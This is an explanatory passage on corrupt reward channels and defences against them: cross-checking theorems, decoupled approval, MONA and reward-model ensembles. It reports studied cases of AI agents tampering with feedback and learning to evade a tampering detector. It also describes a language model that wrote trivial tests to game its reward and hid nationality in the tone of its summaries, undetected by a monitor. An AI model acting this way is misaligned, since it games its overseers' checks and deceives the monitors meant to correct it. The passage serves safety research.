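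This kind of caution would not help the agent in the six-state example. Every state there is worth only 1/6 in some possible world, so a step-by-step worst case ranks them all equally. The grid robot succeeds because it knows which kinds of terrain the designer had in mind and can apply what it learns about one square of grass to every other. The six-state agent has no such information, and in the theorem's class of worlds an agent can't learn anything about one state from a reading in another. The theorem therefore doesn't refute inverse reward design. But systematic errors are the ones that matter in a corrupt reward channel, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a simple model of the designer's errors and left systematic bias to future work.

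### When more evidence helps

Rohin Shah, summarising Russell's book *Human Compatible* and related papers, answers examples of misled agents by arguing that uncertain agents get into serious trouble only when their beliefs about the reward are wrong. He reports Russell's advice that an agent should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis. The CR agent gives every world in its class a positive probability, as Russell advises, but it still loses 5/6 per step in the swapped world. Giving the true hypothesis a positive probability helps only if some later observation can raise that probability. A person reaching for the off-switch could provide such an observation, and Russell argues in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that a robot uncertain about human values has an incentive to leave that switch working.

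In cooperative games of this kind, now usually called assistance games, an agent learns from human actions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the method to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward settings, drawn from a predefined distribution. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which a human and an assistant interact repeatedly. Over T rounds, the pair's total reward falls short of about 63 per cent of the best achievable total by an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also proved that guaranteeing a higher percentage is computationally intractable. Their assistant sees the human's actions but not the state of the world that the human sees. If it misperceived those actions in some states,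 it could be misled like the cooperative robot in Everitt and colleagues' two-state example.

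## Cross-checking rewards from several places

The agent in the six-state example fails because it gets only one reading of each state's reward, from that state itself. Everitt and colleagues call such states *self-observing*. A person in the robot's position could leave the shower, go to the kitchen and ask someone whether standing in the shower had been any use. Everitt and colleagues extended their model so that an agent can also get reports about a state while in other states, and proved that with enough such reports it can learn the true reward of every state.

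### Feedback about other states

The extended model is a CRMDP with *decoupled feedback*. At each step, an agent in state s receives an observed reward, R̂ₛ(s′), for a state s′ that the environment picks at random. If the agent can't learn anything about s′ while it is in s, R̂ₛ(s′) is blank, written #. In an ordinary CRMDP, R̂ₛ(s′) is blank whenever s and s′ differ.

Suppose the house robot can ask about any place from wherever it is, but the short circuit in the shower turns every answer it receives there into a 1. It then gets the following reports.

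| Where the robot is | Report on the hall | Report on the kitchen | Report on the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets only the three entries on the diagonal, 0.1, 0.8 and 1, and prefers the shower. With the whole table, the robot has two reports that the shower is worth 0 and one that it is worth 1.

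An *observation graph* shows which reports are available. It has an arrow from s to s′ if the agent can learn something about the reward of s′ while in s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only arrows are loops from each state to itself, while the table above corresponds to a graph with all nine possible arrows. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2020) uses a similar diagram, over pairs of states and actions, to describe agents that get extra observations about actions they did not take. Those observations are genuine samples, so a single arrow into a pair is enough to learn about it. When reports may be false, the number of arrows matters. (The feedback can also concern a different action in the current state, which is the approach of *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020).)

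### How many reports are enough

The No Free Lunch theorem still applies to decoupled feedback without further assumptions, so Everitt and colleagues again assume limited corruption. In a safe state, every report the agent receives about any state is correct or blank. The same is true in all but at most q of the risky states. Those exceptions are the corrupt states, where any report may be false.

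The example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. A pair such as (0, 1) gives the true rewards, here 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2.

| Agent | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| With decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

The ordinary agent can rule out only (1, 0), because both of its reports would then be false, which would mean both states were corrupt. It can't rule out (0, 0), which requires only state 2 to be corrupt, or (1, 1), which requires only state 1 to be corrupt. The agent with decoupled feedback receives both values in each state. If either value were wrong, both states would be corrupt, so the agent knows that the true rewards are (0, 1).

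In general, q + 1 matching reports from different states are enough to determine the value of a state. At most q of them can be false, so at least one is correct, and since they all match, they are all correct. But an agent may not get q + 1 matching reports. Suppose the reports in state 2 had been (0, 0). The reports from both states would still give state 1 a value of 0, but one would give state 2 a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, and the agent could not tell which was right.

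If at most q states are corrupt, the agent needs reports from at least 2q + 1 states to be sure of the true reward, whatever the corrupt states report. At least q + 1 of those reports are correct and match one another, so the majority is right. With only 2q reports, q false ones can all give the same wrong value and produce a tie. Designers of fault-tolerant computers use the same count when they run 2F + 1 copies of a program so that the majority output is correct even if F machines are faulty.

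This is enough to solve the agent's problem in the six-state example, where states 1 and 6 are corrupt. If the agent can receive reports on all six states from each state, it has six reports on each, one more than the five it needs for q = 2. The four reports from states 2 to 5 are correct, so the agent learns that state 1 is worth 1 and state 6 only 1/6.

An agent can sometimes need fewer reports if it works out which states are corrupt. Suppose q = 1 and only states A and B report on state D, and their reports differ. If A's report on another state E contradicts two matching reports from elsewhere, then A is the corrupt state and B's report on D must be right. Everitt and colleagues mention that this kind of elimination would allow a slightly weaker condition than the one in their theorem.

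### Proving that the true reward is learnable

The theorem covers a class of CRMDPs with decoupled feedback in which the agent can get from any state to any other and corruption is limited as above. It requires that, for every state s′, at least one of the following holds:

- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from some safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

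Some policy then learns the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps. This result doesn't require two of the three properties of an easy environment, namely that the agent can stay in any state and that high rewards are common.

The proof first shows that the reports are enough to determine the true rewards. A report from a safe state is correct, and when there are more than 2q reports on a state, most of them are correct by the argument above. The agent therefore only has to collect every report, which means being in s when the report on s′ arrives, for every pair of states s and s′. Once per pair is enough, because the report on s′ received in s is always the same.

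The second part shows that an agent moving at random will collect them all. Let D be the *diameter* of the environment, the largest expected number of steps between any two states for an agent that takes the best route. Let |A| and |S| be the numbers of actions and states.

1. For any target state s, some fixed policy reaches s in D steps or fewer on average. It therefore reaches s within 2D steps at least half the time, since otherwise the average would exceed D.
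2. An agent that picks actions at random happens to copy this policy for 2D steps with probability 1/|A|^(2D). It therefore reaches s within any stretch of 2D steps with probability at least 1/(2|A|^(2D)).
3. The expected number of such stretches before it succeeds is at most 2|A|^(2D), which makes the expected time to reach s at most 4D|A|^(2D) steps.
4. On each visit to s, the report concerns s′ with probability 1/|S|. The agent needs |S| visits on average, so the expected time to collect this one report is at most 4D|A|^(2D)|S|.
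5. There are |S|² pairs, and adding up their times gives a total of at most 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³.

For a square grid of 25 tiles with five actions (four moves and staying put), the diameter is 8, the distance between opposite corners. The bound is then

4 · 8 · 5¹⁶ · 25³ ≈ 7.6 × 10¹⁶ steps.

At a million steps per second, this would take about 2,400 years. The theorem therefore shows that learning is possible, but gives little indication of how long it takes in practice.

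For this grid, the bound is extremely loose. If the agent stays put when it walks into a wall, a random walker spends equal time on all 25 tiles in the long run. Any given pair then comes up once in 625 steps on average, and the agent needs only several thousand steps to collect every report. In other environments, random movement is as inefficient as the bound suggests. In a corridor eight steps long, where one of the five actions leads forward and the other four lead back to the start, a random walker needs about 490,000 steps on average to reach the far end. An agent that knew the way would need eight.

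Better exploration removes the exponential factor. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, studied how quickly an agent can make a required number of visits to each state when it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Their algorithm treats every state that still needs visits as a goal, and plans a shortest path to the nearest one using an optimistic estimate of where actions lead. It follows that path until it arrives or has learned enough to plan again. If the required visits add up to B, the algorithm needs about

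B·D + D^(3/2)·|S|²·|A|

steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. On the grid, 300 visits to each tile would almost certainly produce a report on every other tile. That makes B = 7,500, and the formula gives about 130,000 steps, compared with 7.6 × 10¹⁶. The algorithm plans its exploration without using rewards, so false readings can't lead it away from the states it still has to visit.

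### From learning the reward to acting well

Everitt and colleagues then returned to the CR agent, the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward and that could lose nearly everything when each state was self-observing. Under the conditions of the first theorem, its average regret vanishes:

lim (t → ∞) of (1/t) · Reg(𝓜, π, s₀, t) = 0.

To prove this, they constructed a simpler agent for comparison. It moves at random until it has learned the true rewards, and then switches to UCRL2, a standard algorithm for environments without corruption. If N is the bound on the time spent exploring, the comparison agent's regret after t steps is at most

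N + c·D·|S|·√(t·|A|·log t) + √t,

where c is a constant of about 42. The last term allows for a small probability that UCRL2 fails. All three terms grow more slowly than t, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. This too can take a long time. On the 25-tile grid, the middle term falls below 0.1 per step only after about a trillion steps, and with the random-walk value of N, the first term takes about 10¹⁸.

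The CR agent by definition maximises expected true reward under its prior, so it does at least as well by that measure as the comparison agent. If it kept losing a fixed amount per step in some world with positive prior probability, its expected regret would eventually exceed the comparison agent's, which is a contradiction. By the same argument, the prior now affects only how long the CR agent takes to do well. Its regret bound in a given world is the comparison agent's bound divided by that world's prior probability, so the bound is a hundred times weaker in a world with a prior probability of 1 per cent.

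### Which kinds of feedback meet the condition

Everitt and colleagues applied the theorem to four ways of teaching an agent what to value: ordinary rewards, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and two methods that other researchers had recently proposed. In *learning values from stories*, an agent infers what people value from the events, actions and outcomes in news reports, novels, films and fairy tales. In one version of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, a person occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of a situation.

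| Method | Where the agent can learn about a given state | Is the condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only in that state | Only if there is no corruption at all |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | In states a few steps away | Often not |
| Learning from stories | Wherever it can hear a story about that state | Yes, if there are more than 2q such places |
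| Occasional careful evaluation | In safe states, such as the laboratory | Yes, if people there can evaluate every state |

An ordinary agent has one report on each state, which is more than 2q only if q is zero. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, if the human chooses one action over another, the states that follow the chosen action are presumably at least as good as those that would follow the other. This gives only the relative value of states close to the agent, not their actual rewards. Everitt and colleagues drew the observation graph for this method informally and left open whether there is a general way to derive it.

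They concluded that stories and careful evaluation can solve the problem of faulty sensors "under reasonably realistic assumptions". Both still have to reach the agent through a sensor. For example, an agent might find a state where its story channel carries only stories about its own greatness, but this does little harm if the agent also hears stories in many other states. The evaluation method needs just one safe state, but the people there must be able to judge every state the agent could enter, including ones they have never seen, and they need an accurate description of the state they are judging. The model assumes they have one, since every report comes with a correct label for the state it concerns.

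Everitt and colleagues thought that agents drawing on several kinds of evidence would probably be the safest, because they could meet the condition most easily. They pointed out that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements, all at once.

### When the robot misreads its supervisor

Everitt and colleagues report that researchers disagreed about whether cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is vulnerable to corruption. Some thought it was not, because the agent treats what it sees as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt it. Others thought it was as vulnerable as ordinary reinforcement learning, because the human's action is just another signal that depends on the reward. The two-state example of a robot that misperceives the human's actions shows that these agents can fail badly, and the theorem helps explain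 why.

The robot can go to state 1 or state 2 whenever it likes, or it can wait and let the human's move decide. The human has two moves. If the robot waits in state 2, move 1 takes them to state 1 with probability 1 − p, and move 2 does so with probability ½ − p. The robot doesn't know p, but it always sees the human make move 2 in this state, and they end up in state 1 half the time. Two explanations are consistent with these observations.

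| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does state 2 garble the robot's view? | Yes | No |
| Value of p | ½ | 0 |
| State the human prefers | State 1 | State 2 |
| Move the human makes in state 2 | Move 1 | Move 2 |
| Move the robot sees | Move 2 | Move 2 |
| Chance of going to state 1 | 1 − ½ = ½ | ½ − 0 = ½ |

The last two rows are the same for both explanations, so waiting longer doesn't help the robot, and it may settle permanently in the wrong state.

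The human's moves in state 1 have no effect on where the two end up, so a human who simply acts on preferences reveals nothing there. State 2 is therefore the only source of information about which state is better. Because one state may be corrupt, the theorem requires either three sources or one safe source.

Part of the difficulty comes from assuming that the human doesn't try to communicate. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the human has an incentive to teach, because both players receive the same reward. If the human and robot had agreed beforehand that move 1 in state 1 means "I prefer it here", the robot could learn the truth in state 1, provided it knew that its view there was reliable. The original game also assumes that each player sees the other's actions correctly, and Everitt and colleagues added the garbling. They note that a single false reading is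 enough to mislead an ordinary agent, while misleading this robot takes a much more elaborate construction, so such robots may be less vulnerable in practice.

### Errors that every source shares

The majority argument depends on what causes a false report. Everitt and colleagues assume that whether a report is false depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, not on which state the report describes. This is a natural assumption for a faulty sensor. Water in the shower affects what the robot hears there, whether about the shower or the kitchen, but not what it hears in the hall.

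Suppose the people in the house judge the kitchen by how clean it looks, and give it 0.8 even when the robot has hidden the dirty dishes in a cupboard. Let "tidy-looking kitchen" be a separate state with a true reward of 0.1. Whether the robot asks about it in the hall, the kitchen or the laboratory, the answer is 0.8. By the model's definition, every place where the robot hears this answer is corrupt. The laboratory was therefore never a safe state, and q equals the number of places, so the condition of more than 2q sources can't be met. But the robot doesn't know this, and if its designers had told it that q was 1, it would treat the unanimous answer as proof that the true reward is 0.8.

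The boat race has the same difficulty. If the boat could check the score for circling in the lagoon from any other point on the course, it would get the same high number. To expose the error, the designers would need a source that reflects the purpose of the race, such as a person who can judge whether the boat should be circling.

Wireheading is a mixed case because a rewired sensor stays with the agent wherever it goes. If the house robot can rewire its sensor, the house has six states, since the sensor can be intact or rewired in each of the three places. Three of these states may be corrupt, so the robot would need seven sources, but it has at most six. Designers could solve this if they knew that every report received through an intact sensor was correct, since those three states would then be safe. The robot would also have to be able to undo the rewiring, because the theorem requires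 every state to be reachable from every other.

Everitt and colleagues accept this limit. They write that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions, and they suggest methods that don't depend on the cause of the corruption, such as choosing at random among good options. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a stronger conclusion about programs that learn from human behaviour. Watching a person in enough different environments resolves many ambiguities about what the person wants, but ambiguity about how the person's choices depart from rationality remains however many environments the program observes. They argue that the program also needs some normative assumptions, and that it can't deduce these from observation alone.

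Using different kinds of sources helps only if they have different weaknesses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies which reward functions each kind of data leaves indistinguishable, even when the data are perfect. If each of two sources distinguishes some reward functions that the other can't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. But most of the sources examined had similar ambiguities within a single environment. Data from several environments looked more promising, though by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument such data would not reveal a person's systematic mistakes.

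Two sources of different kinds may also contradict each other, and with only two there is no majority. The standard Bayesian method is to multiply the probabilities that the two sources give each reward function, which is correct if the agent has an accurate model of how both sources work. If it doesn't, the result can be absurd. Suppose one source gives 99 per cent to reward function A, 1 per cent to C and nothing to B, while the other gives 99 per cent to B, 1 per cent to C and nothing to A. Multiplying them leaves C as the only possibility, although each source gave it only 1 per cent.

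In *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021), Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof proposed that an agent facing such a conflict should consider a broader range of possible reward functions. Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, extends the idea that a written reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants. They compared it with several simpler methods, both in theory and in a toy environment. Every method involved a tradeoff between being cautious and using the available information, and they found that their algorithm and a variant of it balanced the two well. The agent broadens the range because its sources disagree, so it would have no reason to do so if they all overrated the tidy-looking kitchen.

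## Feedback on actions the agent did not take: decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world

The cross-checking theorem requires an agent to collect reports about every state from many other states. An agent can do this on a small grid, but not in an environment with more states than it could ever visit. In 2020 Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind adapted the idea to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network chooses the actions. In their method, described in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, the supervisor judges an action the agent could take in its current state, which may not be the one it takes.

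The motivating example is an automated personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a rating. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in the companion paper *REALab* that such an assistant could get higher ratings by making the user dependent on addictive games, since this would make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. They count this as tampering.

### Corrupt feedback and approval

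Kumar and colleagues extended the CRMDP to a *corrupt feedback MDP*, in which the agent can ask its supervisor questions. Each step starts in some state s and goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action a and submits a query k.
2. The supervisor gives a true answer, Ḟ(s, k).
3. The action leads to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives an observed answer, F̂ = C(s′, k, Ḟ(s, k)).

The corruption function C depends on the new state, so an action can tamper with the next answer. The model also separates the true reward, which is used only to evaluate the agent, from the feedback the agent learns from. The designers choose this feedback, which could be rewards, demonstrations or advice.

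Uesato and colleagues chose *approval* as the feedback. Each query names an action, and the answer is a number expressing how much the supervisor approves of taking that action in state s. Unlike a reward, approval already reflects the action's long-term consequences, so the agent can pick the action with the highest approval at each step without planning ahead. This is called *myopic* optimisation. It works well in the long run only if the supervisor understands the environment well enough to judge actions accurately, which Uesato and colleagues assume.

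They also have to restrict the corruption, because of the No Free Lunch theorem. They assume that each state adds a fixed amount to every answer, whatever the query:

F̂ = Ḟ(s, k) + c(s′).

For example, a button might add ten points to the agent's score. This assumption rules out the reversed twin, because adding the same number to two answers can't change which is higher. It is otherwise more permissive than limited corruption, since any number of states may be corrupt and the added amount may be any size.

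### Why an ordinary learner tampers

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper at each step. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever approval score the agent receives next.

| Action taken | Observed approval if the query is "work" | Observed approval if the query is "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary learner gets feedback only on the action it takes, so it observes 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and it learns to tamper. It would learn this even if tampering worked only one time in five, since the average feedback for tampering would still be 2. Uesato and colleagues show that if tampering adds a large enough amount to the feedback, it can outweigh any difference in true approval.

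A decoupled learner chooses its query independently of its action. If it tampers with probability p, it observes average feedback of 1 + 10p for working and 10p for tampering, so working averages 1 more than tampering whatever the value of p.

Another solution would be for the agent to propose each action and wait for the supervisor's score before carrying it out, so that the action could not affect its own score. But the supervisor would then have to respond at every step. Decoupling offers similar protection and lets the supervisor answer later.

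### The policy-gradient algorithm

Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's parameters, θ, to make actions with high feedback more probable. Let π(k | s) be the probability that the current policy chooses k in state s. The decoupled version repeats four operations:

1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy, and separately draw a query k from the same policy.
3. Carry out a, arrive in s′, and receive the observed approval F̂ of k.
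4. Change the parameters: θ ← θ + α · F̂ · ∇log π(k | s).

Here α is a small step size, and ∇log π(k | s) is the direction of parameter change that makes k more probable. The feedback therefore changes the probability of the query k, not the action a that the agent took. If k = a, this would be the ordinary policy-gradient algorithm.

To see why the corruption cancels, replace F̂ with Ḟ(s, k) + c(s′) and take the average:

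E[F̂ · ∇log π(k | s)] = E[Ḟ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into a product of two averages because s′ depends on a, and the agent drew a and k independently. The second of these averages is zero:

Σ π(k | s) · ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities of all the possible queries always add up to 1. What remains is the average update that the agent would make with uncorrupted approval.

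In the example, let θ be the log-odds of working, and suppose the agent is currently equally likely to work or tamper. Then ∇log π is +½ for "work" and −½ for "tamper", and the four combinations below are equally likely.

| Action taken | Query | Observed approval | Approval × ∇log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | +5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | −5 |

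The average is +0.25, which moves the agent towards working, and it would be the same without any corruption. An ordinary learner's query always matches its action, and the average over those combinations is −2.25, so this learner moves towards tampering. The corruption cancels only on average. The decoupled learner's largest single update is 22 times the average one, so corruption still makes learning noisier.

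Uesato and colleagues could not prove that a neural network trained this way will reach the best policy, which is seldom provable for neural networks. They did prove that, for a simple policy that mixes two fixed experts, the average update never lowers the expected approval. None of this requires the supervisor to recognise tampering, which scores 0 in the example because it accomplishes nothing.

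### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also built a decoupled version of Q-learning that uses approval in place of reward. Drawing the query and the action independently was not enough, because the policy changes during training and influences both draws. While the agent favours tampering, it often tampers and often asks about tampering, so most of the feedback it receives on tampering is inflated.

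Suppose the agent tampers 90 per cent of the time during one half of its training and works 90 per cent of the time during the other half. In each half, it draws its queries with the same probabilities as its actions.

| | Average report on working | Average report on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering phase | 10 | 9 |
| Working phase | 2 | 1 |
| All reports pooled | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| All reports, with correction | 6 | 5 |

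Working is better by 1 in each phase, yet it looks much worse when the agent pools the reports, because 90 per cent of the reports on tampering come from the tampering phase and 90 per cent of the reports on working come from the working phase. An *importance-sampling correction* fixes this by dividing the step size of each update by the probability of the query. Rare queries then count for more, and both phases have equal weight in each estimate. The policy-gradient algorithm doesn't need this correction because its update uses ∇log π, which equals ∇π divided by π and so already includes the division.

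The differences between the estimates provably converge to the true differences in approval if the algorithm uses the correction and keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. Uesato and colleagues tested this on the example with approvals of 1 and 0 and an added 10, running each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates. Corrected Q-learning favoured working more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in 95 runs. In the other five, its initial policy favoured tampering so strongly that it explored too little to learn.

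### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues ran a harder test in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. Two blocks stand on the floor, and the distance between them along one axis represents the current feedback. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading in the episode.

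In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects apples in a large room. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

A reference agent received the true reward directly, without the blocks. Its learned estimates of the value of each action then served as the approval signal for the other agents. The results are averages over two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes.

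| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning, not decoupled | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
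| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The decoupled policy gradient tampered no more often than the reference agent, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably bumped into them by accident. But most of the improvement over the standard learner came from myopic approval, which alone cut tampering from 78 to 18 per cent and raised the return from 1.0 to 13.4. Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered when they came across a block on their way to an apple, but did not go looking for one. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18 to 6 per cent, which is more than the variation between training runs, which was under 3 percentage points. The return also rose from 13.4 to 13.7, but this is too small to mean much, since returns varied by up to 1 between runs.

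The standard learner was also at a disadvantage because it had to discover how to do the task, whereas the approval signal came from an agent that had already learned it.

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering. It reduced the reward when it detected possible tampering and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded one half. When tested on a standard agent that was not in its training data, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. This agent tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

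In a simpler task, Seek-Avoid, the standard learner tampered in 68 per cent of episodes, while every approval agent, with or without decoupling, did so in 3 per cent or fewer. The approval signal in this task itself penalised tampering, so the task is a poor test of decoupling. A set of 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions, allowed a clearer comparison. The decoupled policy gradient achieved more than 80 per cent of the approver's return in all of them, while the version without decoupling did so in 35 per cent.

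### When corruption depends on the question

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings, and it does not strictly hold even in REALab. The assumption fails when an action raises the approval of that action and no other. If the personal assistant makes the user more generous with every rating, it adds the same amount to all answers, and decoupling removes the incentive to do so. But if it gets the user hooked on games, it raises the ratings only of actions that involve games, so the assumption does not hold.

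Suppose that tampering adds 10 to reports on tampering but nothing to reports on working. An agent that tampers with probability p observes an average approval of 10p for tampering and 1 for working. Working looks better when p is below 0.1, so the agent learns to tamper less, but above 0.1 tampering looks better and the agent learns to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still be safe if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such actions at each step, but they left the proof to future work.

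Tampering does less harm if it replaces every answer with the same number, as the water in the robot's shower does. The reports received while tampering then contain no information, but the other reports still favour working, so the average gap shrinks from 1 to 1 − p but never reverses. An agent that tampers all the time, or breaks the channel permanently, stops learning.

Imitation learning, in which an agent copies a demonstrator, shows how much the form of the feedback matters. When the demonstrator's action reached the agent as a number encoded in the blocks, a small displacement changed it to the number of a different action. One imitation method then achieved about half its usual return, and another about a quarter. The same displacement would add a constant to every approval score, leaving the order of the scores unchanged.

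Human approval also takes a lot of time. The agents trained for about 100 million steps with an automatic approver, and no person could answer that many queries. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier approval-based methods that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But decoupling makes the supervisor's job harder, because they must judge actions whose results they never see. The experiments did not test whether people can do this accurately.

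### Myopic approval for language models

Myopic approval produced the largest gain in Unlock Door, and later work at Google DeepMind developed this part of the method without decoupled queries. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must predict this usefulness without relying on what actually happens after the step.

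The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent uses one step to set up an undeserved reward at a later one. An ordinary learner has an incentive to influence all its future states and rewards. Farquhar and colleagues proved that under their method the agent has an incentive to influence only the current state and its immediate reward and approval. The agent can still gain by making a single action look better than it is. Decoupling would remove that incentive only if the action raised the approval of every query by the same amount.

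The method was tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two tasks with two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the problem thoroughly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. Myopic training used the same rewards but did not pass the program's reward back to the test-writing step. The resulting model had a lower observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

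In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary learner scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for references to nationality almost never detected this. The myopic model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and its decisions did not change when the experimenters changed the nationality on the application.

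This protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one variant, an unchanging copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the summary's approval depended on how that decision turned out. The model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality in the decision. Training gave the model no reason to cooperate with its own future decisions, but it could still exploit the copy's predictable reactions.

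Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems. It rules out good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, and it doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. It also depends on the quality of the approval, which in their third environment, Camera Dropbox, came from a policy that already did the task as intended. In that environment, the agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing in two.

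In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this ideal approval with the output of simple classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating.

| Training method | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Myopic, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| Myopic, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for the first two methods come from Farquhar and colleagues' released data, which covers training runs of about a million steps. Heath trained the agent with the best learned approval for only 1,536 steps and mostly relied on single runs. He also warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might produce either more intended behaviour or a return to cheating.

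## Learned judges and verified records as cross-checks for language models

Developers who train language models often have no fixed rule for scoring an answer, so they use a second model, called a learned judge, to score the first one's answers. Like Heath's classifiers, these judges make mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. One defence is to combine several judges, as in the majority-vote theorem. The theorem assumes that most of the reports on each answer are right and that the agent draws the correct conclusion from them, and both assumptions can fail for language models.

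### A vote of five judges

Suppose that each of five judges is wrong about 20 per cent of answers, and that the majority decides. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least three judges are wrong about the same answer is

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The vote therefore reduces the error rate from 20 to 5.8 per cent. If all five judges make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20 per cent. Now suppose that all five judges are wrong about the same tenth of the answers and err independently on the rest, with each judge's overall error rate still 20 per cent.

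| Errors | One judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| Half shared | 20% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Fully shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Extra judges remove the independent errors but not the shared ones.

### Reward models that share their mistakes

A reward model is a learned judge trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested whether combining the scores of five reward models in an ensemble could prevent a language model from exploiting errors in any one of them. They trained five base models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and turned each into five reward models with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a base model with ensembles whose members did not.

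In one test, the reward models picked the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model rated the picks above ordinary output 85.3 per cent of the time for a single reward model, 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with a shared base model and 90 per cent for an ensemble with different base models. Diversity helped, but reinforcement learning still exploited features that every member overrated. Lists made up about 8 per cent of the assistant answers in the preference data, but roughly half of the answers after training. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

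Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for borderline answers but poorly for answers unlike their training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning moves a model's answers away from that data.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

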